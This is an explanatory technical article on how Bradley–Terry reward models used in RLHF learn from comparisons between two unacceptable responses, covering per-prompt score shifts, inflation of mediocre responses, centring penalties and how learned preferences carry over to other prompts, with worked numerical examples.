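# What Bradley–Terry reward models learn from comparisons between two unacceptable responses

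## How do comparisons become scores, and what does a choice between two bad responses say?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on human judgments to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

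The human judgments usually come as comparisons, in which an annotator reads one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this is practical because a rater who has no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

Sometimes both responses are bad, for example because they are false, dangerous or irrelevant, and the annotator still picks one. Such a both-bad pair usually enters the training data like every other pair, as a prompt, a winner and a loser.

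### How annotators produce the pairs

According to Lambert, the largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released for their models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe how they built one of them. They had the annotation company Scale AI give each prompt and its two responses to three to five annotators. Each annotator first rated both responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then judged one response to be slightly better, better or much better than the other.

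NVIDIA's annotators had no option for a tie. Under this rule, called forced choice, an annotator must name a better response even when both are bad. The only exception was for egregious cases, which annotators could mark "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. Under their guidelines, annotators should choose the shorter response if the two are otherwise equal.

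The guidelines also show how a pair of bad responses can get an ordinary label. Under them, annotators mark a response "better" if it is misleading or misses some of the instructions while the other is wrong or ignores the instructions entirely. They use the same label when both responses are correct and follow the instructions but one is clearer. A reader who sees "response 2 is better" in the dataset cannot tell which case produced it.

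### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians use for paired comparisons of all kinds. Write r(x,A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model sets

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Zhao is careful to call this a tractable approximation and no claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

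Training runs the formula backwards. The developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number from the model's internal state at the end of the response. For each labelled pair they compute the gap, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(gap).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.05 when the gap is 3, 0.69 when the gap is 0, and 3.05 when the gap is −3, meaning the model scored the rejected response higher. The formula uses nothing else about the pair, so although the network reads both responses to score them, its only feedback on those scores comes through their difference.

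### Two wrong times for Singapore

NVIDIA's guidelines include a good example of a pair in which both responses are bad. The prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8pm and the other 10pm. The right answer is 5am the next day, or 4am when San Francisco is on daylight saving time, so both are wrong by many hours.

The guidelines use the pair to illustrate "Neither response is valid". Suppose instead that four annotators have to choose, and that three of them pick 10pm, perhaps because it misses by two hours less. The total loss over the four votes, with g for the score of "10pm" minus the score of "8pm", is

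L(g) = −3 log σ(g) − log σ(−g).

It is smallest where the model's probability matches the observed share of votes, that is where σ(g) = 3/4. Solving for g gives ln 3 ≈ 1.10. So the votes settle the gap, and they settle nothing more. Here are three ways to place the two responses, all of which fit the votes equally well:

| Score of "10pm" | Score of "8pm" | Gap | Average loss per vote | Responses above a cutoff at 0 |
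|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 10pm only |
| −4.00 | −5.10 | 1.10 | 0.56 | neither |
| 6.00 | 4.90 | 1.10 | 0.56 | both |

A reader who knows the time in Singapore would like the middle row. The loss gives no reason to prefer it.

The general statement takes two lines to prove. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). Then

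r′(x,A) − r′(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) − r(x,B) − c(x) = r(x,A) − r(x,B),

and therefore −log σ(r′(x,A) − r′(x,B)) = −log σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)).

Call c(x) a per-prompt shift. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so c(x) can differ for every prompt without changing the total loss. It could be +6 for the Singapore question and −40 for a request for a poem. Zhao gives the same proof and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. They encountered the problem when combining several reward models into one, because the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own c(x).

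Any particular trained network still gives each of the Singapore responses a definite score. How high the two score overall depends on the network's initial weights, what it learned from other prompts and when training stopped, and the votes on this pair cannot correct that level if it is too high. On the responses in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the scores of NVIDIA's best model ran from −33.50 to 2.65, so a pass mark of zero would be close to the top of the range.

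Developers have long set the zero point of reward scores by hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, noted that adding a constant to every reward left their loss unchanged. Before starting reinforcement learning, they added a constant that made responses written by their own labellers score 0 on average. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of earlier OpenAI work on summarisation, describes the same step with human reference summaries as the anchor. This convention, which developers apply after training the reward model, shifts the scores for all prompts by the same amount, so it cannot correct a c(x) that varies from prompt to prompt. An average of 0 for human-written responses also doesn't make 0 the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable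 responses.

### The same vote on two good responses

Another example in NVIDIA's guidelines has two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one of which is better formatted and includes a few more facts. If three of four annotators prefer that one, the total loss is again −3 log σ(g) − log σ(−g), the gap that minimizes it is ln 3, and the average loss per vote at that gap is 0.56. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish this pair from the earlier one.

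Collecting more votes does not show whether both responses are good or both are bad. With 3,000 votes against 1,000 instead of 3 against 1, the loss is a thousand times larger for every value of g, and its minimum stays at g = ln 3. The extra votes make the estimate of the gap more precise but do not constrain c(x). A different loss would not help either. If annotators split three to one over two bad responses and three to one over two good ones, the votes are identical, so no method can distinguish the cases from the votes alone. Even splits are also ambiguous, because annotators can split evenly over two terrible responses or two excellent ones.

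Real datasets can hold more than one comparison per prompt, which can improve the ranking but still doesn't show which responses are acceptable. Suppose someone adds the response "5am the next day", and 19 of 20 annotators prefer it to 10pm. The fitted gap between those two is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, so the reward model now places 10pm well below the right answer. But a decent poem may also lose 19 to 1 against a superb one, which gives the same gap. A large gap shows that a better response exists, not that the lower-scoring one is unacceptable. Adding any c(x) to the scores of all three Singapore responses also leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

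Recording how much better the winner is does not determine the level of the scores either. Wang and colleagues tried two losses that use the strength of preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". One is −log σ(gap − m), which requires a wider gap for stronger preferences. The other is −m log σ(gap), which gives stronger preferences more weight. When they trained from scratch, the second loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench and the plain loss scored 91.5. Both losses that use m depend on the scores only through the gap, so the two-line proof applies to them too.

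### What the label does convey

A label comparing two bad responses is still useful because it records which flaw people mind more. If annotators prefer 10pm, a reward model might learn that a smaller error is better than a larger one. Over many such pairs, it could learn, for example, that people prefer an honest wrong answer to a confident one, or an incomplete recipe to a poisonous one. A reward model that lacked these preferences would rank bad responses at random.

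Comparisons can also pick up differences that a coarse rating scale misses. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating. That figure covers pairs at every level of quality, so it only suggests that two responses at the bottom of the scale can differ in ways worth learning.

Repeated votes on the same pair also indicate the size of the gap between the two scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work showing that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the loss above, recovers the true parameters. For a single prompt, it can recover only the gaps between scores. A gap also reflects how much annotators agree. If three out of four people prefer 10pm, the fitted gap is ln 3 whether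 their preferences are faint or strong.

A single vote shows which response was preferred, but not by how much. The loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it for a single label or a unanimous set of labels. In practice, the scores stay finite mostly because developers stop training early, commonly after one pass through the data, and because the same weights have to fit thousands of pairs at once.

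Published datasets often have only one label per pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and averaged them. If three annotators slightly preferred 10pm and one slightly preferred 8pm, the label would be "10pm is slightly better", with no record of the dissenting vote. The reward model would have to infer the strength of the preference from other, similar pairs.

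### What people do with the scores

Whether a free c(x) does any harm depends on how a developer uses the scores. Three uses matter here.

In best-of-n, the simplest method, the developer samples n responses to one prompt from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Since c(x) raises all n scores equally, it doesn't change which one is returned. If the two responses are 8pm and 10pm, best-of-2 returns 10pm under every row of the table.

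Filtering means scoring a large collection of responses to many prompts, usually to build training data, and keeping those above a cutoff. The cutoff may be a fixed score or, in pooled selection, whatever score keeps a chosen fraction of the pool. Filtering depends heavily on c(x). The last column of the table shows three different outcomes for a cutoff at 0, from three sets of scores that fit the votes equally well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make the same point about pooled selection in *Poolwise*: a per-prompt shift leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged, but it moves all of a prompt's responses up or down the common scale and so can change which responses are kept.

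In reinforcement learning the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, with a weight β, holds the language model close to its starting point. Zhao derives the ideal result: the new probability of a response is its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies every term by the same factor, and the rescaling removes it. In theory, then, reinforcement learning is as safe from per-prompt shifts as best-of-n. (Actual training only approximates this ideal, and some algorithms have to learn the typical score of each prompt as they go.)

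The gap alone has a large effect in reinforcement learning. A gap of ln 3 triples the odds of 10pm against 8pm when β = 1, and multiplies them by 3^10, about 59,000, when β = 0.1. If the language model hardly ever produces the right time, training on these scores will mostly teach it to give the more popular wrong one.

The algebra leaves three concerns about pairs of bad responses for experiments to settle. First, a response that wins only because its rival was worse gets the same credit in training as a good response that wins on merit, so mediocre responses may end up with inflated scores. Second, one network scores every prompt with the same weights, so what it learns from a bad pair may distort scores on other prompts, where nobody compared similar responses. Third, a score cutoff chosen on one set of prompts may accept confident nonsense or reject good responses on another.

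## Do such labels raise the scores of mediocre responses?

Whether a score counts as inflated depends on whether it is compared with the response's starting score, the score of a good response to the same prompt, or the score of a good response to another prompt. When a response wins only because its rival was worse, the Bradley–Terry loss usually raises its score above where it started. Whether it also overtakes good responses depends on which responses the annotators compared, where the scores started and, in a real network, what the model learned from the rest of its data.

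### What a vote does to the two scores

The arithmetic is easiest if we imagine a reward model that stores one adjustable number for each response. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the same simplification to study how reward models go wrong.

Write r⁺ for the score of the preferred response and r⁻ for the other. The derivatives of the loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), are

∂loss/∂r⁺ = −(1 − σ(gap)) and ∂loss/∂r⁻ = +(1 − σ(gap)).

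Training moves each score a small step against its derivative. With step size α, the preferred score goes up by α(1 − σ(gap)) and the other goes down by the same amount. The factor 1 − σ(gap) is the probability that the model had given to the choice the annotator didn't make. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the gap is 3, and 0.95 when the gap is −3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, since pairs that the model already ranks confidently contribute almost nothing. (The survey puts the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores. By the formula they are larger still where the model has the pair the wrong way round.)

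Because the rise and the fall are equal, the sum of the two scores never changes. In the Singapore example, three of four annotators chose 10pm over 8pm, both wrong, so the gap between their scores settles at about 1.10. If both scores started at 0, 10pm finishes at 0.55 and 8pm at −0.55. If both started at −2, they finish at −1.45 and −2.55.

So 10pm gains 0.55 because voters preferred it to another wrong answer. The scores of the two correct explanations of photosynthesis change by the same amounts, since the vote and the starting scores were the same. If all four scores started at 0, the less popular explanation is now 1.10 below 10pm, even though the explanation is correct and 10pm is wrong.

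However, training can lower the winner's score. Suppose 10pm had started at 3 and 8pm at 0. That gap is too wide for a three-to-one vote for 10pm, so training narrows it by lowering 10pm to 2.05 and raising 8pm to 0.95.

### A right answer that nobody compared

The right answer, "5am the next day", is a third response with a starting score of 0. Nobody has compared it with anything, so its score has no gradient and stays at 0. If the two wrong times also start at 0, the votes raise 10pm to 0.55, and best-of-n over the three responses returns 10pm. If they start at −2, the same votes raise 10pm only to −1.45, and best-of-n returns the right answer.

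One more comparison removes the dependence on the start. Let four annotators compare 5am with 10pm, and let three of them choose 5am (the fourth is in a hurry). Both gaps now have to be 1.10, and the three scores still have to add up to what they added up to before:

| Response | Start | After 10pm against 8pm | After 5am against 10pm as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5am the next day | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
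| 10pm | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 8pm | 0 | −0.55 | −1.10 |

The new comparison removes 10pm's entire gain. If the two wrong times had started at −2 and the right one at 0, the final scores would be −0.23, −1.33 and −2.43, with the same order and gaps.

In 1957 Ford proved that a unique, finite set of best-fitting scores (up to a shared constant) exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) recounts. In such a chain, each response has beaten the next at least once. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), the condition can fail in two ways: annotators never compared some group of items with the rest, or they never preferred any member of some group to any item outside it. With a unanimous vote, the condition fails in the second way, so the order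 is clear but no finite gap between the scores fits best. The uncompared right answer is a more serious problem because the votes don't even determine where it ranks. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that no amount of data can rank two items from groups that annotators never compare with each other.

Most reward-model data falls far short of Ford's condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with chatbot arenas, where people vote on the answers of competing language models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

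With one pair per prompt, each comparison links only two responses. If both are bad, no comparison connects them to a good response, whether to that prompt or to another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. A larger group is more likely to include a good response, which would rank above the mediocre ones. If all nine are bad, the best of them still has no good response above it. Sun and colleagues also argue that nothing in the theory requires the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would supply links that ordinary datasets lack entirely.

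### Too few votes, or too little training

Comparing a poor response with a good one gives only weak protection against an inflated score if the comparison rests on a single vote. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one good response, whose true reward is 1, and two poor ones, whose true reward is 0. Annotators compare the good response with the first poor one a thousand times and with the second only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second poor response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the best fit puts its reward infinitely far above the good response's. This error can occur without any comparison between two poor responses, and the scores alone would not easily distinguish it from inflation caused by such comparisons.

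The proposed remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the annotators' labels with the model's own predicted probabilities during training. Score gaps with many votes behind them still move to match the votes, while those with few votes stay near their starting values. If two bad responses were compared in only one vote, the method would leave both scores close to where they began. This avoids inflation above the starting score but doesn't establish whether the starting score was reasonable.

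Stopping training early can leave a wrong answer with a higher score than the right one. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, the difference between any two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses, regardless of the quality of their opponents. Suppose 10pm, a wrong answer, beats each of three worse answers by three votes to one, then loses to the right answer, 5am, by one vote to three. 10pm has ten wins and six losses, a balance of +4, while 5am has three wins and one loss, a balance of +2. After the first step, 10pm therefore has the higher score, even though it lost to 5am. Further training corrects the order, and the scores settle at 1.54 for 5am and 0.44 for 10pm.

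So a response can gain a temporary lead by beating many bad rivals, even when the data contain the comparison that should rank it correctly. Zhu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same theorem, that early stopping works well because responses with few comparisons can't gain much. Both readings follow from the algebra. But even a single pass through the data consists of many gradient steps, and the theorem doesn't show how much of the lead would remain after them.

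### When the scores share weights

A neural network computes all scores from the same weights, so a label comparing 10pm with 8pm also changes the score of 5am. The right answer's score is therefore generalised from other pairs instead of keeping its starting value.

The sum of the two scores is no longer constant either. For a small step, it changes by approximately

α(1 − σ(gap)) × (‖∇r⁺‖² − ‖∇r⁻‖²),

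where ∇r is the list of derivatives of a score with respect to the weights and ‖∇r‖ is its length. The two scores rise and fall by equal amounts only if the two lengths match. Otherwise both can go up together. Take a crude model that multiplies the number of sentences in a response by a single weight w, starting from w = 0. If the 10pm response has three sentences and the 8pm response has two, the three-to-one vote leads to w = 1.10 and to scores of 3.30 and 2.20. Both wrong answers have gained, including the one that lost. Had the two-sentence response won instead, w would be −1.10 and both would have dropped below zero.

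Sun and colleagues prove that the reward gaps a network learns converge to the true ones with enough comparisons, under assumptions about the smoothness of the true reward. This guarantee applies to pairs like those in the training data, so if annotators saw only bad responses to some type of prompt, it doesn't cover the gap between those responses and a good one.

### Centring each pair

Since the votes leave the level of each pair open, some developers set it with an extra term in the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues needed one to make the scores of several models comparable. Their centring penalty pushes the sum of the two scores in a pair towards zero:

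loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where η is a small positive number. (They print the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which taken literally would reward large sums. Their description makes clear that they mean a penalty.)

The penalty has the same derivative, 2η(r⁺ + r⁻), with respect to both scores, so it moves them by the same distance in the same direction and does not change the gap between them. If the Singapore pair starts at −4.00 and −5.10, one of the placements that fit the votes perfectly well, the sum is −9.10. With η = 0.01, the penalty is then 0.83, more than the average loss of 0.56 per vote. Training raises the scores to 0.55 and −0.55. A pair that starts at 6.00 and 4.90 falls to the same scores.

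The penalty amounts to assuming that every pair has the same average quality. This is wrong for a pair of bad responses, and it produces the inflation that people worry about. The winner of a bad pair ends up above zero, and so scores higher than the loser of a good pair, which ends up below zero. If the network had learned from other data that both Singapore answers deserve a low score, the penalty would work against this.

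It is a different operation from the global normalisation in InstructGPT, where OpenAI added one constant to every score. Put the Singapore pair at −4.00 and −5.10, and the two photosynthesis explanations at 2.00 and 0.90:

| | Wrong times for Singapore | Explanations of photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −4.00 and −5.10 | 2.00 and 0.90 |
| After adding 1.55 to every score | −2.45 and −3.55 | 3.55 and 2.45 |
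| After centring each pair | 0.55 and −0.55 | 0.55 and −0.55 |

Both methods bring the average of the four scores to zero. Centring also removes the difference between the prompts' average scores, while the global constant keeps it. Keeping the difference is useful if it was right and harmful if it was wrong.

The penalty makes sense for its original purpose. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) train many small scoring networks on top of one language model and use the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Suppose one network scores the Singapore pair at 6.00 and 4.90 and another scores it at −4.00 and −5.10. The gap is the same in both cases, but the spread of the scores would suggest great uncertainty about each response. Melikidze and colleagues add the penalty with a weight of 0.01 to stop this drift. Developers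 can also switch it on in TRL, a software library for training language models, through a setting that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as penalising non-zero mean rewards.

The penalty can affect the gaps between scores once a response appears in more than one pair. In the three-way Singapore example, the score for 10pm would have to be the negative of the scores for both 8pm and 5am, which is impossible if those two differ. Training therefore moves the scores closer together. With η = 0.01 for each vote, both gaps shrink from 1.10 to about 1.00, but the order stays the same.

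Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, use a term that looks similar. They saw the distribution of scores swing widely while training the reward model for the chatbot ChatGLM, and added (r⁺)² + (r⁻)² to the loss to steady it. This pulls each score to zero separately. Since

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = ½(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ½(r⁺ − r⁻)²,

it amounts to a centring penalty plus a penalty on the gap. For a unanimous pair, centring alone still lets the gap grow without limit, whereas this term with a weight of 0.01 would stop it at about 3.4. On the level of bad pairs the two have the same weakness, because both pull the pair's average to zero whatever its quality.

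A real network may satisfy either term only partly, because the terms have small weights and the network has to fit everything else too. But its input includes the prompt, so it could learn the usual score for each type of prompt and subtract it. On hard prompts, where most sampled responses are wrong, zero would then fall in the middle of the wrong answers' scores. This is an inference from the form of the penalty, and nobody seems to have checked it.

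### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains reward models with and without pairs of bad responses and compares how they score mediocre responses. The derivations above show that inflation is possible and when it would occur, but not how large it is in practice.

In the closest experiment, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024, *Varying Shades of Wrong*) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They sampled ten answers to each question, threw away the correct ones and paired up the rest. To choose the less wrong answer in each pair, they used a language model or, in some runs, a measure based on the true answer. For example, if the shortest path between two points has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 such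 pairs per run. Accuracy on shortest-path problems rose from 14.2% to as much as 30.3%, and accuracy across four tasks rose by 4.5 percentage points on average.

So rewarding the lesser of two mistakes did not simply teach the model to make more mistakes. This is weak evidence that reward models are equally safe, because their scores are not constrained in the same way. The probabilities that a language model gives to all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of a very wrong answer raises the probability of other answers, possibly including right ones. A reward model's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. However, in the same experiment, on a task about filling in missing facts, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy got worse in four of eight runs. The measure doesn't show whether the model had become overconfident or underconfident.

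*AIR* (2025) also trained language models with DPO and compared sets of pairs with similar margins but different absolute scores. Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 led to benchmark results 9.35 points higher overall than pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. *AIR* suggests that low-scoring pairs risk amplifying noise from poor responses. Noisy labels could produce that difference without inflating the scores of mediocre responses, and a response that scores 6 may be acceptable.

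Hou and colleagues come closest to describing the symptom in a reward model. They found that scores differed greatly between tasks and prompts, and they warn that a high score is not a reliable sign of quality unless one accounts for both. They attribute the differences to style and length, among other things, and did not test whether pairs of unacceptable responses contribute.

HelpSteer2 includes absolute ratings, so it provides much of the data needed for a direct test. A researcher could train two copies of one network, one without the pairs in which both responses have low ratings and the other without an equal number of other pairs. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so the researcher would also need a good response to each prompt whose two responses were both rated low. The researcher would then compare how far each copy scores the good response above the preferred low-rated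 one, since this gap doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount.

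## What does the model carry over from a bad pair to other prompts?

A reward model uses the same weights to score every response, so training it on a comparison between two wrong answers about the time in Singapore also changes how it scores poems and recipes. Whether the change helps depends on how the two bad responses differ. If one has less of the flaw that makes both unacceptable, the model can learn to penalise that flaw across prompts. If they differ only in something else, such as tone, the model learns only about tone.

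### A shared flaw cancels out

The simplest model with shared weights describes each response by a list of features φ, such as its politeness or its number of errors, and multiplies each feature by a weight:

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The gap between the preferred and the rejected response is then w·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), and the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to each weight is

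∂loss/∂wᵢ = −(1 − σ(gap)) × (φᵢ⁺ − φᵢ⁻).

If both responses have the same value for a feature, the difference is zero and the feature's weight gets no gradient from the pair, however serious the flaw. Shared merits cancel in the same way, so the model learns nothing about relevance from two responses that are equally relevant or equally irrelevant.

Some reward models really have this form. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, freeze an 8-billion-parameter language model and train only a linear layer on top of it, so φ is the frozen network's internal state. More often developers train the whole network. Then the derivatives ∇r of a score with respect to the weights take the place of φ. After one small training step of size α, the score of any response z, to any prompt, changes by approximately

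α(1 − σ(gap)) × ∇r(z)·(∇r⁺ − ∇r⁻).

So z's reward rises if z has more in common with the preferred response than with the rejected one, as measured by these derivatives. Anything the preferred and rejected responses share still cancels out.

In the extreme case, the two responses are identical. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) found 2,504 such pairs in a public dataset of 77,012, where truncation had removed the differences between the responses. The reward gap for such a pair is 0 and the loss is ln 2 whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing from it.

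### A polite answer to the wrong question

Suppose two responses are both off-topic, but one is polite and the other is rude. The model has two features, one that is 1 for polite responses and 0 for all others, and one that is 1 for off-topic responses and 0 for relevant ones. Both weights start at 0, and three of four annotators prefer the polite response.

Both responses are off-topic, so that feature cancels and the gap between their scores equals the weight on politeness. That weight settles at ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the weight on being off-topic stays at 0. On any other prompt, a polite off-topic response scores 1.10 and a plain relevant one scores 0, so the model predicts that people would choose the off-topic response 75% of the time.

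The model has correctly learned that people prefer politeness when all else is equal, but it hasn't learned to penalize off-topic responses. Adding more pairs of this kind would not teach it to, no matter how many.

Suppose the only feature is the number of factual errors, and a response with one error wins three of four votes against a response with three errors. The score gap is w × (1 − 3) = −2w. Setting it to ln 3 gives w ≈ −0.55 per error, so the two responses score −0.55 and −1.65. An error-free response scores 0, which correctly puts it above both, even though no annotator has seen one. This extrapolation depends on the model subtracting the same amount for every error. A more flexible model could fit the same vote by penalising only the second and third errors, which would give an error-free response the same score as a response with one error.

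A single comparison between a relevant and an off-topic response repairs the politeness case. Let four annotators compare a plain relevant response with a polite off-topic one, and let three choose the relevant one. The gap is now 0 − (1.10 + w), where w is the weight on being off-topic, and it has to equal 1.10. So w becomes −2.20:

| Response | Score after the off-topic pair | Score after the extra comparison |
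|---|---|---|
| Polite, relevant | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Plain, relevant | 0 | 0 |
| Polite, off-topic | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Rude, off-topic | 0 | −2.20 |

The extra comparison can come from any prompt because all prompts share the same weights. If each response had a separate score, as in the previous section's arithmetic, the comparison would have helped only on its own prompt. The result also depends on which responses are compared. If both responses in the extra comparison had been polite, the same vote would have set the weight at −1.10, and a polite off-topic response would only tie with a plain relevant one.

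Ordinary datasets contain many pairs where only one response is off-topic, and the language model that the reward model is built on may already represent relevance well. The danger is greater for flaws that both responses in a pair usually share. Shared flaws are likely when both responses come from the same language model, such as one that nearly always invents its citations.

### Evidence that models extrapolate from weak pairs

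The best evidence for the error example comes from training language models with DPO, whose loss also depends on the difference between two scores. DPO computes these scores from the language model's own probabilities.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, both below its usual number. Afterwards it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they instead trained it to imitate the three-heading responses, it averaged 4.4. Training it to prefer two headings over three lowered the average to 1.1, and training it on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average at 6.1.

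The model learned from the pairs which direction was better, then extrapolated far beyond both responses and far beyond anything a reader would want. This is harmless for factual errors, because the best a response can do is contain none, but politeness, length and caution have no such limit.

At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's original data, for which much stronger models wrote and judged the responses, gave 63.0. This shows that the preferred response needn't be especially good. It is weaker evidence about unacceptable responses, since GPT-4o rated the preferred ones 3.98 out of 5 on average. A difference in quality also didn't always help. Training a model to prefer a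 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse.

They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier that learns from two weak teachers. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' parameters, so errors that both teachers share equally cancel out. The student improves if the better teacher's advantage outweighs the remaining errors. Those errors do the most harm when they point in the same direction as the student's own, which is rare when there are many dimensions. If neither teacher is closer to the truth than the other, the difference contains only errors.

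Yao and colleagues, who trained on wrong answers alone, come closest to the error example with a three-blank puzzle. They score each wrong answer by the share of blanks it fills correctly. Their results also show how an error pair can turn into a politeness pair. Language-model judges identified the less wrong of two answers at most 70.9% of the time, and picking the longer answer was right 47 to 49% of the time, no better than chance. An annotator who can't tell which answer is less wrong may well decide by length or tone, and the model then learns that preference from the label.

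### Scores that ignore the prompt

Politeness is visible in the response alone, while relevance depends on the prompt as well. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split a score into two parts along these lines:

r(x,y) = r₁(x,y) + r₂(y).

r₂ is called the prompt-free reward. Unlike the per-prompt shift c(x), it does not cancel from the reward gaps, and it can come to dominate them. Almost every pair in a dataset has different responses from the other pairs, so a network can reduce the loss by learning which kinds of response tend to win, without using the prompts.

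Mao and colleagues checked this on a strong public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They took pairs from two of its training datasets and rescored each pair under randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred near their original values. A per-prompt shift can't explain this, because they always scored both responses in a pair under the same prompt.

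Pairs of off-topic responses probably make the problem worse. If neither response addresses the prompt, annotators have little reason to prefer either one based on the prompt, so the label depends on the responses alone. This is an inference, since Mao and colleagues did not examine such pairs separately.

They estimate the part of a pair's reward gap that doesn't depend on the prompt as the number Δ at which the average of σ(gap − Δ) over many prompts is one half. The average gives more weight to prompts that would plausibly produce those two responses. During training, they update first on pairs with a small or negative Δ and put the rest back for later. In a test dataset where annotators chose the longer response in 80% of pairs, this raised a small model's average RewardBench score from 50.6 to 55.8.

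In another test, they paired the same two responses with two different prompts. They copied half of the pairs, added an instruction to be as short or as long as possible to each copied prompt, and reversed the label to match the instruction. A model that used the prompts properly could have learned from both versions. With ordinary training, the score fell from 52.0 on the original data to 46.4 with the copies added, while their method scored 51.6.

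The method would postpone further politeness pairs once the weight on politeness had grown, but it could also postpone useful pairs. For example, a recipe that calls for bleach is bad whatever the prompt, so the penalty for it should not depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their additive split may not suit every reward model, and they don't use r₁ on its own as a score.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests the politeness example more directly. It takes 300 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench 2 and rewrites the preferred response in several ways. One rewrite stays on topic, and another is longer, polite and fluent but drifts from the question. A reward model passes if it scores the on-topic version higher. The paper's own training method increased the difference between the two versions' scores without making the model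 favour longer responses. Researchers could use this test to compare reward models trained with and without pairs of off-topic responses.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score one response under its own prompt and several wrong ones, and count how often its own prompt gives the highest score. With four wrong prompts, random scoring would put the correct prompt first one time in five. This test is harder to interpret, because a wrong prompt with a high c(x) can get the highest score even if the model penalizes the response for not fitting it.

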